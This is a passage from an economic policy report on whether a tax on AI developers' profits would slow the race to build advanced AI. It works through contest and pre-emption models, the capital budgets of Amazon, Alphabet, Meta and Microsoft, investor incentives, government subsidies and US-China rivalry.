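In the contest, spending is proportional to the prize, so it falls by the same share. For three firms and a total prize of 900, the results are:

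| What the prize consists of | Cut in the prize from a 30% tax | Total spending (600 without the tax) |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | 30% | 420 |
| Half as much power as money | 20% | 480 |
| Equal amounts | 15% | 510 |
| Twice as much power as money | 10% | 540 |
| Nine times as much power as money | 3% | 582 |

Raising the tax rate has a limited effect. If power is worth twice as much as profit to a firm, even a tax that took all profit would cut the prize by only a third. The profit cap, which looked strong in the last section, has the same weakness. With profits capped at 450 and no other prize, each of the three firms spent 100. If the winner also gained power that each firm valued at 9,000, each would spend 2,100.

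Money buys computing capacity, staff and political influence, so a tax on profits may also reduce a developer's power a little, which the sum leaves out. If a 30% tax also cut the value of power by 10%, and money and power had been worth the same before the tax, the prize would fall by 20% instead of 15%.

Nobody knows the ratio of W to M, and it surely differs from person to person. Another billion dollars can't matter much to Musk, who was already the richest man in the world when the trial began. More money would matter more to an early Anthropic employee with a mortgage. Since the founders make most of the decisions about speed, the relevant ratio is probably closer to Musk's than to the employee's.

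### Ideals need capital

Supporters of the tax have a good reply. Even founders who race out of conviction need a great deal of money from investors who expect a profit.

OpenAI's founders learned this early. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that hardware and staff would require large amounts of capital, perhaps approaching $10 billion for the hardware alone. In September, Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions in donations but wasn't sure of more. By January 2018, Brockman was reporting that people who believed in AGI had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, pointed out that DeepMind had cost about $250 million in 2016, while its parent company earned around $20 billion. He thought OpenAI's best hope was to attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". At the end of 2018, Musk told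 OpenAI to raise billions per year immediately or forget it.

OpenAI's founders announced that they did not need to generate financial returns. Three years later, in 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The founders may have cared about the mission as much as ever, but they now had to care about profits too, because their investors did.

The tax can therefore slow a founder who is indifferent to money, by deterring investors. Suppose an investor can put 100 into a developer that has a one-in-five chance of returning 1,000 and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 200. A 30% tax on the profit of 900 leaves 730 if the developer succeeds, or 146 on average. If the investor wants an average of at least 150 to take such a risk, the developer doesn't get the money, however much its founder values W, because the founder can't pay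 investors with power.

How much a profit tax slows development depends on how much the developer needs additional money and how close its investors are to walking away. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the following year, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". That is very unlikely to be true of a leading developer today, when one large data center costs many times as much. But in March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, told him that four or five large corporations were interested in investing even if OpenAI capped their returns, and that they seemed willing to do so "just for access reasons". A company that invests to get the technology for its own business will accept a much lower return, and therefore a much higher tax.

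## The case that large firms and investors would keep spending

Google might spend heavily on AI even if it never expected AI itself to earn anything. It makes most of its money by selling advertisements next to search results, and people who ask another company's chatbot instead don't see them. Google can keep those people only if its own AI is about as good, so part of its AI budget is defensive investment, which means spending to protect a firm's existing profits against a rival's new technology.

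Google's investors already worry about this. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes a fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise" and reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when revenue reached $63.4 billion. At that level, search brings in about $250 billion a year, so a rival that took a tenth of it would cost Google about $25 billion in annual revenue.

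A tax on AI profits alone would leave that $25 billion unchanged. If a government took 30% of the profit from chatbots and AI agents but nothing extra from search advertising, Google would keep less of what its AI earned. But it would lose just as much advertising income if it fell behind, so protecting the income that a rival's AI could take would remain part of its incentive to lead.

The line between the two kinds of profit is blurry, which helps the tax a little. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described people using ordinary search and Google's AI answers as one "seamless search experience". A government could count income from ads beside AI answers as AI profit, and the tax would then reach much of search. But Google would have a strong incentive to report that income as ordinary search income, and it knows its accounts better than the tax office does.

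### What it is worth to keep a rival out

Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 100. A newcomer is developing a technology that would let it enter. If it enters, competition pushes prices down and each firm earns 35, so the newcomer will spend up to 35 to get in. The incumbent would lose 65, so it will spend up to 65 to develop the technology first and keep the newcomer out.

The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because two competing firms together earn less than one monopolist, 70 against 100 in this example. Economists call acting on that advantage pre-emption. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the argument about patents. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, summarizes their thesis that a monopolist can have reason to outspend even rivals that are better at research.

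With a 30% tax on all profit and no deduction for spending on the technology, the incumbent keeps 70 if it stays alone and 24.5 if it shares the market, so staying alone is worth 45.5. Entering the market is worth 24.5 to the newcomer. The most each firm would spend has therefore fallen by 30%. If the firms can deduct the spending, these limits don't fall, because each unit spent saves 0.3 in tax. Spending 65 then costs the incumbent only 45.5 after tax, which is what staying alone is worth to it.

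Under a 50% tax on profit above 50, a monopolist earning 100 pays 25 and keeps 75. If it has to share the market, it earns 35, which is below the threshold, and pays no tax. Keeping its monopoly is therefore worth 40 after tax.

| Tax | Most the incumbent will spend | Most the newcomer will spend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| 30% of all profit, spending not deductible | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| 30% of all profit, spending deductible | 65 | 35 |
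| 50% of profit above 50, spending not deductible | 40 | 35 |
| 30% of AI profit only, spending not deductible | 65 | 24.5 |

The last row assumes that the incumbent's profit comes from search and the newcomer's from AI.

The windfall tax lowers the incumbent's spending limit from 65 to 40, but may not change what anyone spends. In the simplest version of the model, the firm willing to spend more is certain to win, so the incumbent has to spend only slightly more than the newcomer's limit, which is 35 with or without the tax. The incumbent can do that unless the tax rate exceeds 60%, which would push its own limit below 35. If the incumbent can deduct its spending, its limit returns to 65, because once it has spent 50 it has no profit left above the threshold.

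Taxing AI profit alone leaves the incumbent just as willing to compete but weakens the newcomer, so the incumbent can win by spending about 25 instead of 35. In that case, development slows and the incumbent keeps its older profits.

AI companies don't know each other's spending limits, and the company with the biggest budget doesn't always win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* compares two kinds of model. In models like Gilbert and Newbery's, even a tiny lead lets the leader behave like a monopolist and still shut its rival out, so there is hardly a race. In others, past research gives a firm no head start on the next discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and all compete hard until one succeeds. AI in 2026 looks more like the second kind, since several companies keep spending record sums and none has deterred the others. An incumbent in that position can't guarantee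 a win by spending one unit more than its rival, and how much it stands to lose matters a good deal.

Salant objects that Gilbert and Newbery assume nobody can sell a patent. He argues that if firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, and pre-emptive patenting never happens. In the example, the newcomer could develop the technology and then sell it to the incumbent for between 35 and 65.

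That objection is serious for AI, because large companies can license a startup's model, invest in the startup or try to buy it, but it doesn't show that the tax would slow the race. If the incumbent and the newcomer split the difference, the sale price is 50. A 30% tax on the sale leaves the newcomer with 35, as much as it could have earned by entering the market with no tax. The incumbent's untaxed search profits then fund the newcomer's part in the race, unless competition authorities block the sale.

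### What the four biggest spenders say

Executives have been telling shareholders for years that they would rather build too much than too little. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and Google, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, made a similar point in October 2026, saying "By the time you need it, it's too late" in an interview described in Lake's *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (2026).

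Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has gone furthest, arguing that the main risk is "moving too slowly" rather than "wasting a few hundred billion dollars", as quoted in the newsletter article *The $700 billion AI bill*. In *Muse Wonder*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he later recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to write a check for "$100 billion, $200 billion" for models he hadn't yet seen. He asked Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, whether it would work. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (2026) reports that Wang said this wasn't clear at all.

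Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, kept warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Zuckerberg admitted that she had scared him a little, but he went ahead. A tax on AI profits would have slightly lowered the expected return, but he had already accounted for the chance of losing most of the money.

Zuckerberg has a particular reason to fear being second in AI. Apple and Google control the phones on which people use Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Apple let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, which Meta said cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Zuckerberg calls building under Apple's restrictions "formative", though he says he isn't after a platform for its own sake (Wallace 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*). If people start shopping and messaging through AI agents, whoever owns the agents could restrict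 Meta as Apple did. Meta would pay a lot to avoid that, even if its own agent, Muse, never made a profit.

Amazon and Microsoft talk more about customers than about threats. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, calling AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" on the company's October earnings call. He added that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the same week that demand still exceeded supply.

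Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to other companies, so some of this spending meets existing customer demand and isn't necessarily racing. But Jassy also said that customers who spend more on AI spend more on Amazon's ordinary cloud services. A customer who moves its AI work to Microsoft might therefore move its databases and storage too. This gives Amazon a reason to keep spending on AI to protect its existing cloud profits, which a tax on AI profits wouldn't cover.

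All these people were speaking to investors or the public, and they had huge bills to justify. Anyone who has just spent $50 billion in a quarter has a reason to call caution the bigger risk, so their budgets are better evidence than their statements.

### The budgets and where the money comes from

The four companies spent $412 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $154 billion in 2023, according to *The $700 billion AI bill*. By Fitzgerald's count, they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. Most of this spending is on data centers and the chips inside them.

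| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Older business that AI could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Ordinary cloud services, shopping |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | Search advertising |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | Social media advertising |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (an estimate) | $170 billion | Office software, ordinary cloud services |

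In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it did so because suppliers were late with computing capacity. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion combined in 2027. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a forecast of $1.2 trillion for tech infrastructure more broadly.

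The companies' older businesses have paid for most of this spending so far. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its running costs and capital spending. The four companies together had about $62 billion of it over the year to September, so as a group they covered their capital spending from what their businesses brought in. That was down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its more than 20 years as a public company, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Over the past year, Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

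"We can fund this plan," Jassy told analysts. He's probably right, but the companies now need other people's money as well as their own. Meta is moving money out of its virtual reality business and creating a new class of stock. Partners will own most of two of its data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion. Meta is putting up 20% of the cost and will then pay rent. The Next Web cites a Nikkei estimate that Meta has about $420 billion of debt off its balance sheet.

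Much of the future spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't begun. If Congress passed a profit tax in 2027, Alphabet would already have signed for several years of equipment and energy. The tax could affect later contracts, but a company that has already committed to pay for chips will almost certainly use them.

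This evidence doesn't prove that the companies would spend the same under a tax, because they chose these budgets while their profits were lightly taxed. But Alphabet kept its plan for 2026 and promised a significant increase for 2027 even though its free cash flow had turned negative. Its shares fell sharply soon afterward, along with other AI shares that autumn. To change Alphabet's spending plans, a tax would have to change what the company expects to lose if it stops.

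### Investors who bet on dominance

OpenAI and Anthropic have no old search business to protect, so they have to offer investors a share of an enormous market that mostly doesn't exist yet. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic put its total addressable market at $30 trillion, as Karpf notes with some scorn. A total addressable market is what all sellers together would take in if every possible customer bought, and $30 trillion is roughly a quarter of what the whole world produces in a year. The figure is a sales pitch that makes sense only if AI does a large part of the work that people are now paid to do.

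If Anthropic captured a tenth of that market and kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would make $900 billion a year. After a 50% tax, it would still have $450 billion, nearly as much as Alphabet's annual revenue. An investor who believes in that outcome would still invest despite the tax.

OpenAI's first outside investors accepted a cap on returns of 100 times their investment, which works like a 100% tax on anything above it. They invested even though OpenAI also warned them that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The cap was so high that it would have mattered only if they were already very rich.

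A small chance of a huge return can still be worth funding under a high tax, but only if the average return is high. The investor in the last section wanted an average of at least 150 back for every 100 put in, and a 30% tax was enough to make a one-in-five chance of 1,000 unacceptable. A one-in-fifty chance of 10,000 has the same average return of 200 before tax, and the same tax lowers it to about 141, so the investor would refuse that too.

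For a company like OpenAI in 2019, though, nobody could calculate the average. It depended on how likely the investor thought a hundredfold return was, and people who disagreed about AGI could easily disagree about that by a factor of ten. For a possible return of 10,000 on a stake of 100, the investor needs to believe in at least this chance of success:

| Tax on the gain | Lowest chance at which the investor puts in money |
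|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| 30% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 13.8% |

A 30% tax would deter only investors who put the chance of a payoff between 1.5% and 2.1%. Those who put it at half a percent would not have invested anyway, and those who put it at 5% or 10% would still invest, even under a 70% tax. A tax would reduce the money available if much of it came from investors near the borderline, which is possible because a company that needs tens of billions can't raise it all from enthusiasts.

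Investors also disagree about whether anyone will dominate. Chris Wood, an equity strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, expects the boom to end in massive losses of capital as cheaper Chinese models take market share. When Fortune's editor put this to Porat, she called it illogical to say that companies with more customers than they can serve couldn't earn a return. If Wood is right, there won't be much profit to tax, and firms and investors will have spent heavily without a tax slowing them down. If Porat is right, they will still have large profits after paying the tax. A 30% tax would affect returns much less than which of these forecasts proves correct.

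Big companies could keep spending on AI even if they didn't expect to dominate the market. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described all four big companies as pursuing dominance, but Zuckerberg's podcast interview includes a segment titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". Meta could share the AI market with the other three and still have been right to spend if it would otherwise have lost its advertising business to them.

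### A different leader at a similar speed

Supporters of a tax can accept most of this and reply that some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on outside investors. If a tax drives away only the hesitant investors, these companies may still have to cut back, while Alphabet keeps spending its search profits. The tax would then affect the race, though perhaps not as intended, because it might change who leads more than it slows the leader.

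The contest from earlier in this report gives an idea of the sizes. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, but now the incumbent stands to gain 65 by winning and the newcomer 35. A 30% tax on AI profit alone, with no deduction, cuts the newcomer's prize to 24.5 and leaves the incumbent's unchanged. The two firms settle at these amounts:

| | Incumbent spends | Newcomer spends | Total | Incumbent's chance of winning |
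|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 14.8 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 65% |
| 30% tax on AI profit only | 12.9 | 4.9 | 17.8 | 73% |

Under a tax on AI profit alone, the newcomer cuts its spending by 39% and the incumbent by only 13%. Total spending falls by 22%, which slows the race somewhat, but most of the cut comes from the firm that was already less likely to win. A tax on all profit, including profit from search, would have cut each firm's spending by 30% and left their chances of winning unchanged. Anyone who wants a tax to slow the race therefore has a good reason to prefer a broad one, even though a tax on AI alone sounds better targeted.

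If the tax pushed a developer out, the race could slow by more. Three equal firms competing for a prize of 900 spend 600 between them, while two spend 450. Fewer teams also mean a lower risk of disaster in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. So changing who leads can sometimes change the speed of the race too. But a smaller group of companies would then control the technology, an outcome many supporters of AI taxes want to prevent.

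The startups would probably survive, however. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to AI developers, which gives them reasons to keep a startup going that other investors lack. A tax that drove other investors away might only make the startups more dependent on the large firms, with about as many people building similar models.

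Cloud companies also depend on the startups. If startups raise less money, they rent fewer computers, and the cloud companies that built data centers for them lose revenue. The International Monetary Fund calls the revenue commitments behind these deals "wrong-way risk", according to The Next Web, because the investment goes bad at the same time as the promised revenue. A tax that seemed to affect only startups could therefore reduce what they spend with Amazon or Microsoft, which would make part of those companies' own spending look less worthwhile.

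The rich firms' cash may not protect them for much longer. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, their businesses will have to bring in roughly $300 billion more than they did over the past year, or the companies will have to raise the difference from lenders and shareholders. Lenders will want to know what is left after tax. Alphabet could probably still borrow whatever it needed, since it could repay the debt from its search profits. Amazon has less room to borrow because it fell $42.4 billion short of covering its spending over the past year.

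## The case that governments would make up what the tax takes

A developer that runs short of money can ask its government for help, as well as its lenders and shareholders, and its government may want it to win the race. Congress could tax AI profits one year and help pay for data centers the next, and many members could vote for both without seeing a contradiction. Senator Kelly wants to tax the excess profits of AI firms, and he also says the United States has to be at the forefront of technology.

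Some skeptics therefore expect governments to give back to AI companies what the tax takes. Their argument is stronger than it first sounds, because a government can cancel the tax's effect on the speed of development and still keep much of the revenue. But the subsidies AI companies already get don't prove the skeptics right. A subsidy offsets the tax only if the government pays it because of the tax, or if the tax makes the subsidy worth more.

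### Why a partial refund can be enough

Suppose a firm expects a profit of 100 after spending 50 on computing. The government adds a 30% surtax on top of the ordinary tax, lets the firm deduct its computing costs, and refunds 20% of those costs. The firm pays 30 in surtax and gets 10 back, so it is 20 worse off than before.

The firm is also deciding whether to spend another 10 on computing to release its next model a little sooner. It expects the earlier release to bring in an extra 9.

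| | Firm keeps under its current plan | Firm keeps if it spends 10 more |
|---|---|---|
| No surtax or refund | 100 | 99 |
| 30% surtax | 70 | 69.3 |
| 30% surtax and 20% refund | 80 | 81.3 |

The firm loses money by hurrying if there is no refund, so it waits whether or not there is a surtax. The refund turns that loss into a gain of 1.3, so the firm hurries, even though the government still takes nearly 18 more from it than it gives back. The firm owes most of the tax whether or not it spends the next 10, but it gets the extra refund only if it does.

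A tax is harder to offset if firms can't deduct their spending. In the contest between three equal firms for a prize of 900, a 30% tax with no deduction cut total spending from 600 to 420. A refund of 30% of spending would bring it back to 600, because the prize and the cost of competing for it would both be 30% lower. The winner would pay 270 in tax and the government would refund 180, so the government would be 90 better off and the race would be as fast as before. With a 35% refund, the firms would spend 646, more than they did without the tax, and the government would still keep 44.

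In principle, then, a government could use the revenue from the tax to refund developers in full. But developers would want the refund while they were building, and the government would collect the tax only once they made profits, which could be years later. The government would have to borrow in the meantime, and it would lose the money if the profits never came.

The form of the help matters as much as the amount. A refund on computing makes each further increase in speed cheaper, while a fixed grant of 10 doesn't change the price of the next server. A grant can still speed up a developer that has run out of cash, but it does little for one that already spends as much as it wants to.

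### What governments already pay

The table below gives some of the main ways the American and Chinese governments support AI and the chips it needs. The estimates for tax breaks cover every industry and come from the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which works out the cost of tax bills for Congress. The other amounts are those the governments and companies involved announced at the time.

| Support | Size | What it does for developers |
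|---|---|---|
| U.S. write-offs for equipment | $363 billion over 2025–34 | Makes servers cheaper |
| U.S. write-offs for domestic research | $141 billion over 2025–34 | Makes research cheaper |
| U.S. write-offs for factory buildings | $141 billion over 2025–34 | Helps chip suppliers |
| Larger U.S. tax credit for chip factories | $15 billion over 2025–34 | Helps chip suppliers |
| Pentagon contracts (2025) | Up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Adds a customer |
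| U.S. government stake in Intel (2025) | $8.9 billion | Gives a chip supplier cash |
| U.S. loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor (2025) | $1 billion | Adds power, which Microsoft has agreed to buy |
| China's third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Finances chip suppliers |
| Shanghai's computing vouchers (2025) | 600 million yuan ($84 million) | Makes computing cheaper |

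The write-offs are by far the largest item. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America's Economic Growth* (2025) explains that the law permanently allows businesses to deduct the full cost of new equipment and research immediately. Under the old rules, a business could immediately deduct only 40% of the cost of new equipment in 2025 and 20% in 2026, and it had to spread its research costs over five years.

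An immediate write-off is closer to an interest-free loan than a gift, because the business would have got the deductions eventually. A company that buys servers for $100 saves $21 in tax this year at the 21% federal rate. If it had to spread the deduction equally over five years, it would save the same $21 in total, but at 8% interest those savings would be worth only about $18 today. The immediate write-off is therefore worth about $3 on a $100 purchase.

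The official estimates follow the same pattern. The equipment write-off costs the government $65 billion in 2026 but only $16 billion in 2034, because by then companies will already have taken deductions they would otherwise be claiming. The new law also let companies catch up on deductions for past research. In a letter to Senator Warren, Barthold (2025), who heads the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, estimated that canceling this provision would raise $67 billion in fiscal 2026 but nothing in total over ten years.

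Still, a loan of that size helps a company that is spending more than it earns. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) puts the 2025 tax breaks at between $17 billion and $19 billion each for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and just under $14 billion for Meta. Together, these tax breaks equal about a sixth of the four companies' capital spending that year. Not all of the tax breaks reward building. According to The American Prospect (2026), close to $12 billion of Microsoft's savings came from writing off equipment and $12.6 billion of Meta's from research, but Alphabet's largest savings came from exports.

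The direct payments are small by comparison. The four Pentagon contracts come to at most $800 million, about 0.1% of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. The government paid for its stake in Intel with grants it had already awarded, so Intel got little new money. The Energy Department has offered four of its sites for AI data centers, which may help developers more by saving them time than by saving them rent.

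China's support is harder to add up because much of it comes from provinces and cities. Besides the chip fund, Beijing set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in early 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. Cheap power and computing vouchers lower the cost of developing AI faster. The vouchers are small compared with an American company's budget, but a few million yuan of free computing can help a Chinese startup a lot.

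These programs show that both governments are willing to pay for AI and could pay more through the same channels. None of the programs began as compensation for an AI profit tax, since neither country had one.

### Why a government would want to cancel its own tax

People who think the United States is in a race with China see more at stake in taxing AI than in taxing other industries. A tax that makes American furniture more expensive leads Americans to buy some foreign furniture, but a tax that lets China build the most powerful AI first may, in their view, give China a military advantage that the United States can never reverse. A government that agreed would consider the cost of a subsidy trivial by comparison and would pay almost any amount to keep its developers ahead.

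*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several versions of this view and argues against it. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

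Concern about safety could also be a reason to refund the tax through subsidies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. On this view, a tax that slowed only American developers would use up the lead too early, and refunding it would help preserve that lead.

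In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, such a government has an enmity close to 1, because it considers a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was falling behind. An official willing to take that risk would readily spend a few billion dollars on computing credits.

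Rendall and colleagues think the race between states is overstated. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that this story about China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from it. They object to Aschenbrenner's plan because it assumes China would not attack first, and because an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home.

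China's public behavior is limited evidence, since a government with a secret program would try to look relaxed. Some of the talk of a race also comes from China. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington sought talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States kept loosening its limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. Washington tightened those limits again in November 2026, which weakens their argument.

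Whether the race with China is real matters less for the tax than whether the people who write budgets believe it is. A government that believes China is racing will pay the same subsidies whether or not it is right. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China might start racing because Americans keep saying it already is.

The race is also a convenient argument for people who oppose AI taxes anyway. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power could weaken American competitiveness. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites the competition for technological leadership when it defends states' tax exemptions for data centers. Both groups would probably oppose these taxes even if China had no AI industry. The argument may still be right, but its popularity in tax debates is weak evidence of how much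 Congress would pay to stay ahead.

### The offset that needs no vote

Part of the offset would be automatic. If Congress added a 30% surtax to the 21% corporate tax and kept the ordinary definition of profit, companies could deduct the cost of equipment under both taxes. A profitable company that bought servers for 100 would then save 51 in tax in the first year instead of 21. The 2025 write-offs, which let companies deduct the whole cost immediately instead of over five years, would be worth about 7 instead of 3, even though Congress had not voted to make them more generous.

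This is also why the surtax alone didn't change the firm's decision in the earlier example. With immediate deductions, it worked like a cash-flow tax, as did the 30% tax and 30% refund in the three-firm contest.

Only companies with enough taxable profit can use the deductions right away. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Publishes New Independent Analysis Revealing Republican "Bonus Depreciation" Tax Break* (2025) cites official data showing that companies earning over $1 billion a year claimed more than 80% of corporate equipment write-offs from 2018 to 2022. Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* finds that immediate write-offs raise investment most at small firms and those short of cash, but those firms still need profits to deduct them from. So the automatic offset would favor Alphabet over OpenAI, as a tax on AI profit alone does.

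Congress could withdraw the immediate write-off. Senator Warner's bill of July 2026 would deny it to data centers that do at least 20% of their work on AI, unless they meet a high environmental standard. Senator Wyden proposed something similar in August, along with a tax on data centers' gross receipts.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in the Tax Foundation analysis *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. They oppose it because it could push investment abroad. But they describe the change as mainly a shift in timing, with revenue turning negative from 2034, and expect it to shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. If taking the write-off away does so little, granting it can't have sped up AI very much, at least for companies that could easily borrow. A later section looks at what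 developers did when Congress took away the research write-off.

### States that are taking the money back

Anything beyond the write-offs would need politicians to choose to help AI companies, and in 2026 many state politicians were choosing not to. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2026) counted 38 states with tax incentives for data centers. Most of these states waive sales tax on servers and other equipment, so the cost grows with every new building without a vote. Pluribus News reports that Texas first expected its exemptions to cost $130 million in one fiscal year, then raised the estimate twice, to more than $1 billion.

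That growth has made the exemptions a target. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favors cutting them back, at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict them, and eight states passed one. Only Maine repealed all its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programs without new legislation. Priest (2026) reports in *Data centers dominated 2026 session* that Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 after residents objected to proposed data centers. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end Washington State's last exemption for new data centers, which would raise more than $25 million a year.

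Virginia came closest to doing what the skeptics predicted. It approved the country's first statewide tax on data centers' electricity but kept their sales tax exemption, which is worth more than a billion dollars (Taylor (2026), *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The exemption's supporters could have lost, however. The dispute over it had left the legislature without a budget at the end of its regular session.

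Voters have mostly favored taxing or restricting the industry over supporting it. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In September, California's governor signed seven laws regulating data centers, and Ortiz (2026), in *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, describes an electorate that has turned against the industry. In November, voters rejected data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They were worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, not about the speed of AI, but politicians who have just lost an argument about electricity bills will be slow to propose a new computing subsidy.

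Losing these exemptions would probably slow AI only a little. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that repeal could raise the cost of data centers by 7% or more. Conversely, a new exemption that made computing 7% cheaper would raise spending in the taxed contest from 420 to about 450, well short of the 600 that the firms spent with no tax. Citing tax commissions and academics, one defender of the exemptions told Pluribus News that 90% of data center investment wouldn't have happened without them. That may be true within a particular state, but a company that decides not to build in Phoenix will often build in Texas instead.

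### What Washington would have to decide

The federal deficit makes new subsidies harder to pass. The Congressional Budget Office expects the 2025 tax law to add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over a decade (Washington Examiner, *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*, 2025). An AI tax would raise money, but its sponsors have already promised it to workers. If Kelly's surtax paid for unemployment benefits, Congress would have to borrow or cut other spending to refund developers' computing costs as well.

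But deficits didn't stop Congress from passing the write-offs, and they rarely stop it from spending on defense. A more serious problem is that the offset argument only works if Congress is worried enough about China to give back what the tax takes, but not enough to reject the tax in the first place. If Senator Rounds, who thinks a tax would drive AI development elsewhere, helps to defeat it, there will be nothing to refund.

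Such a Congress could still exist. Some members might accept a surtax only in exchange for a subsidy in the same bill. Or Congress might pass the tax when voters were angry about AI profits, and subsidize developers only later, after a Chinese company released a model that beat the American ones. In the second case, the tax could slow the race until the subsidy began.

Talks between China and the United States could make such a scare less likely or less damaging. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a three-day summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working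 groups could keep disputes from escalating.

In November, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

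The US and Chinese governments are trying to make the race less likely to start a war, but neither has agreed to slow down. Nothing they announced would limit subsidies, write-offs or cheap power. If they agreed to such a limit, a tax on AI profits would be much harder to offset, because each government could cut its support without fearing that the other would keep paying. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

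### Who could afford it

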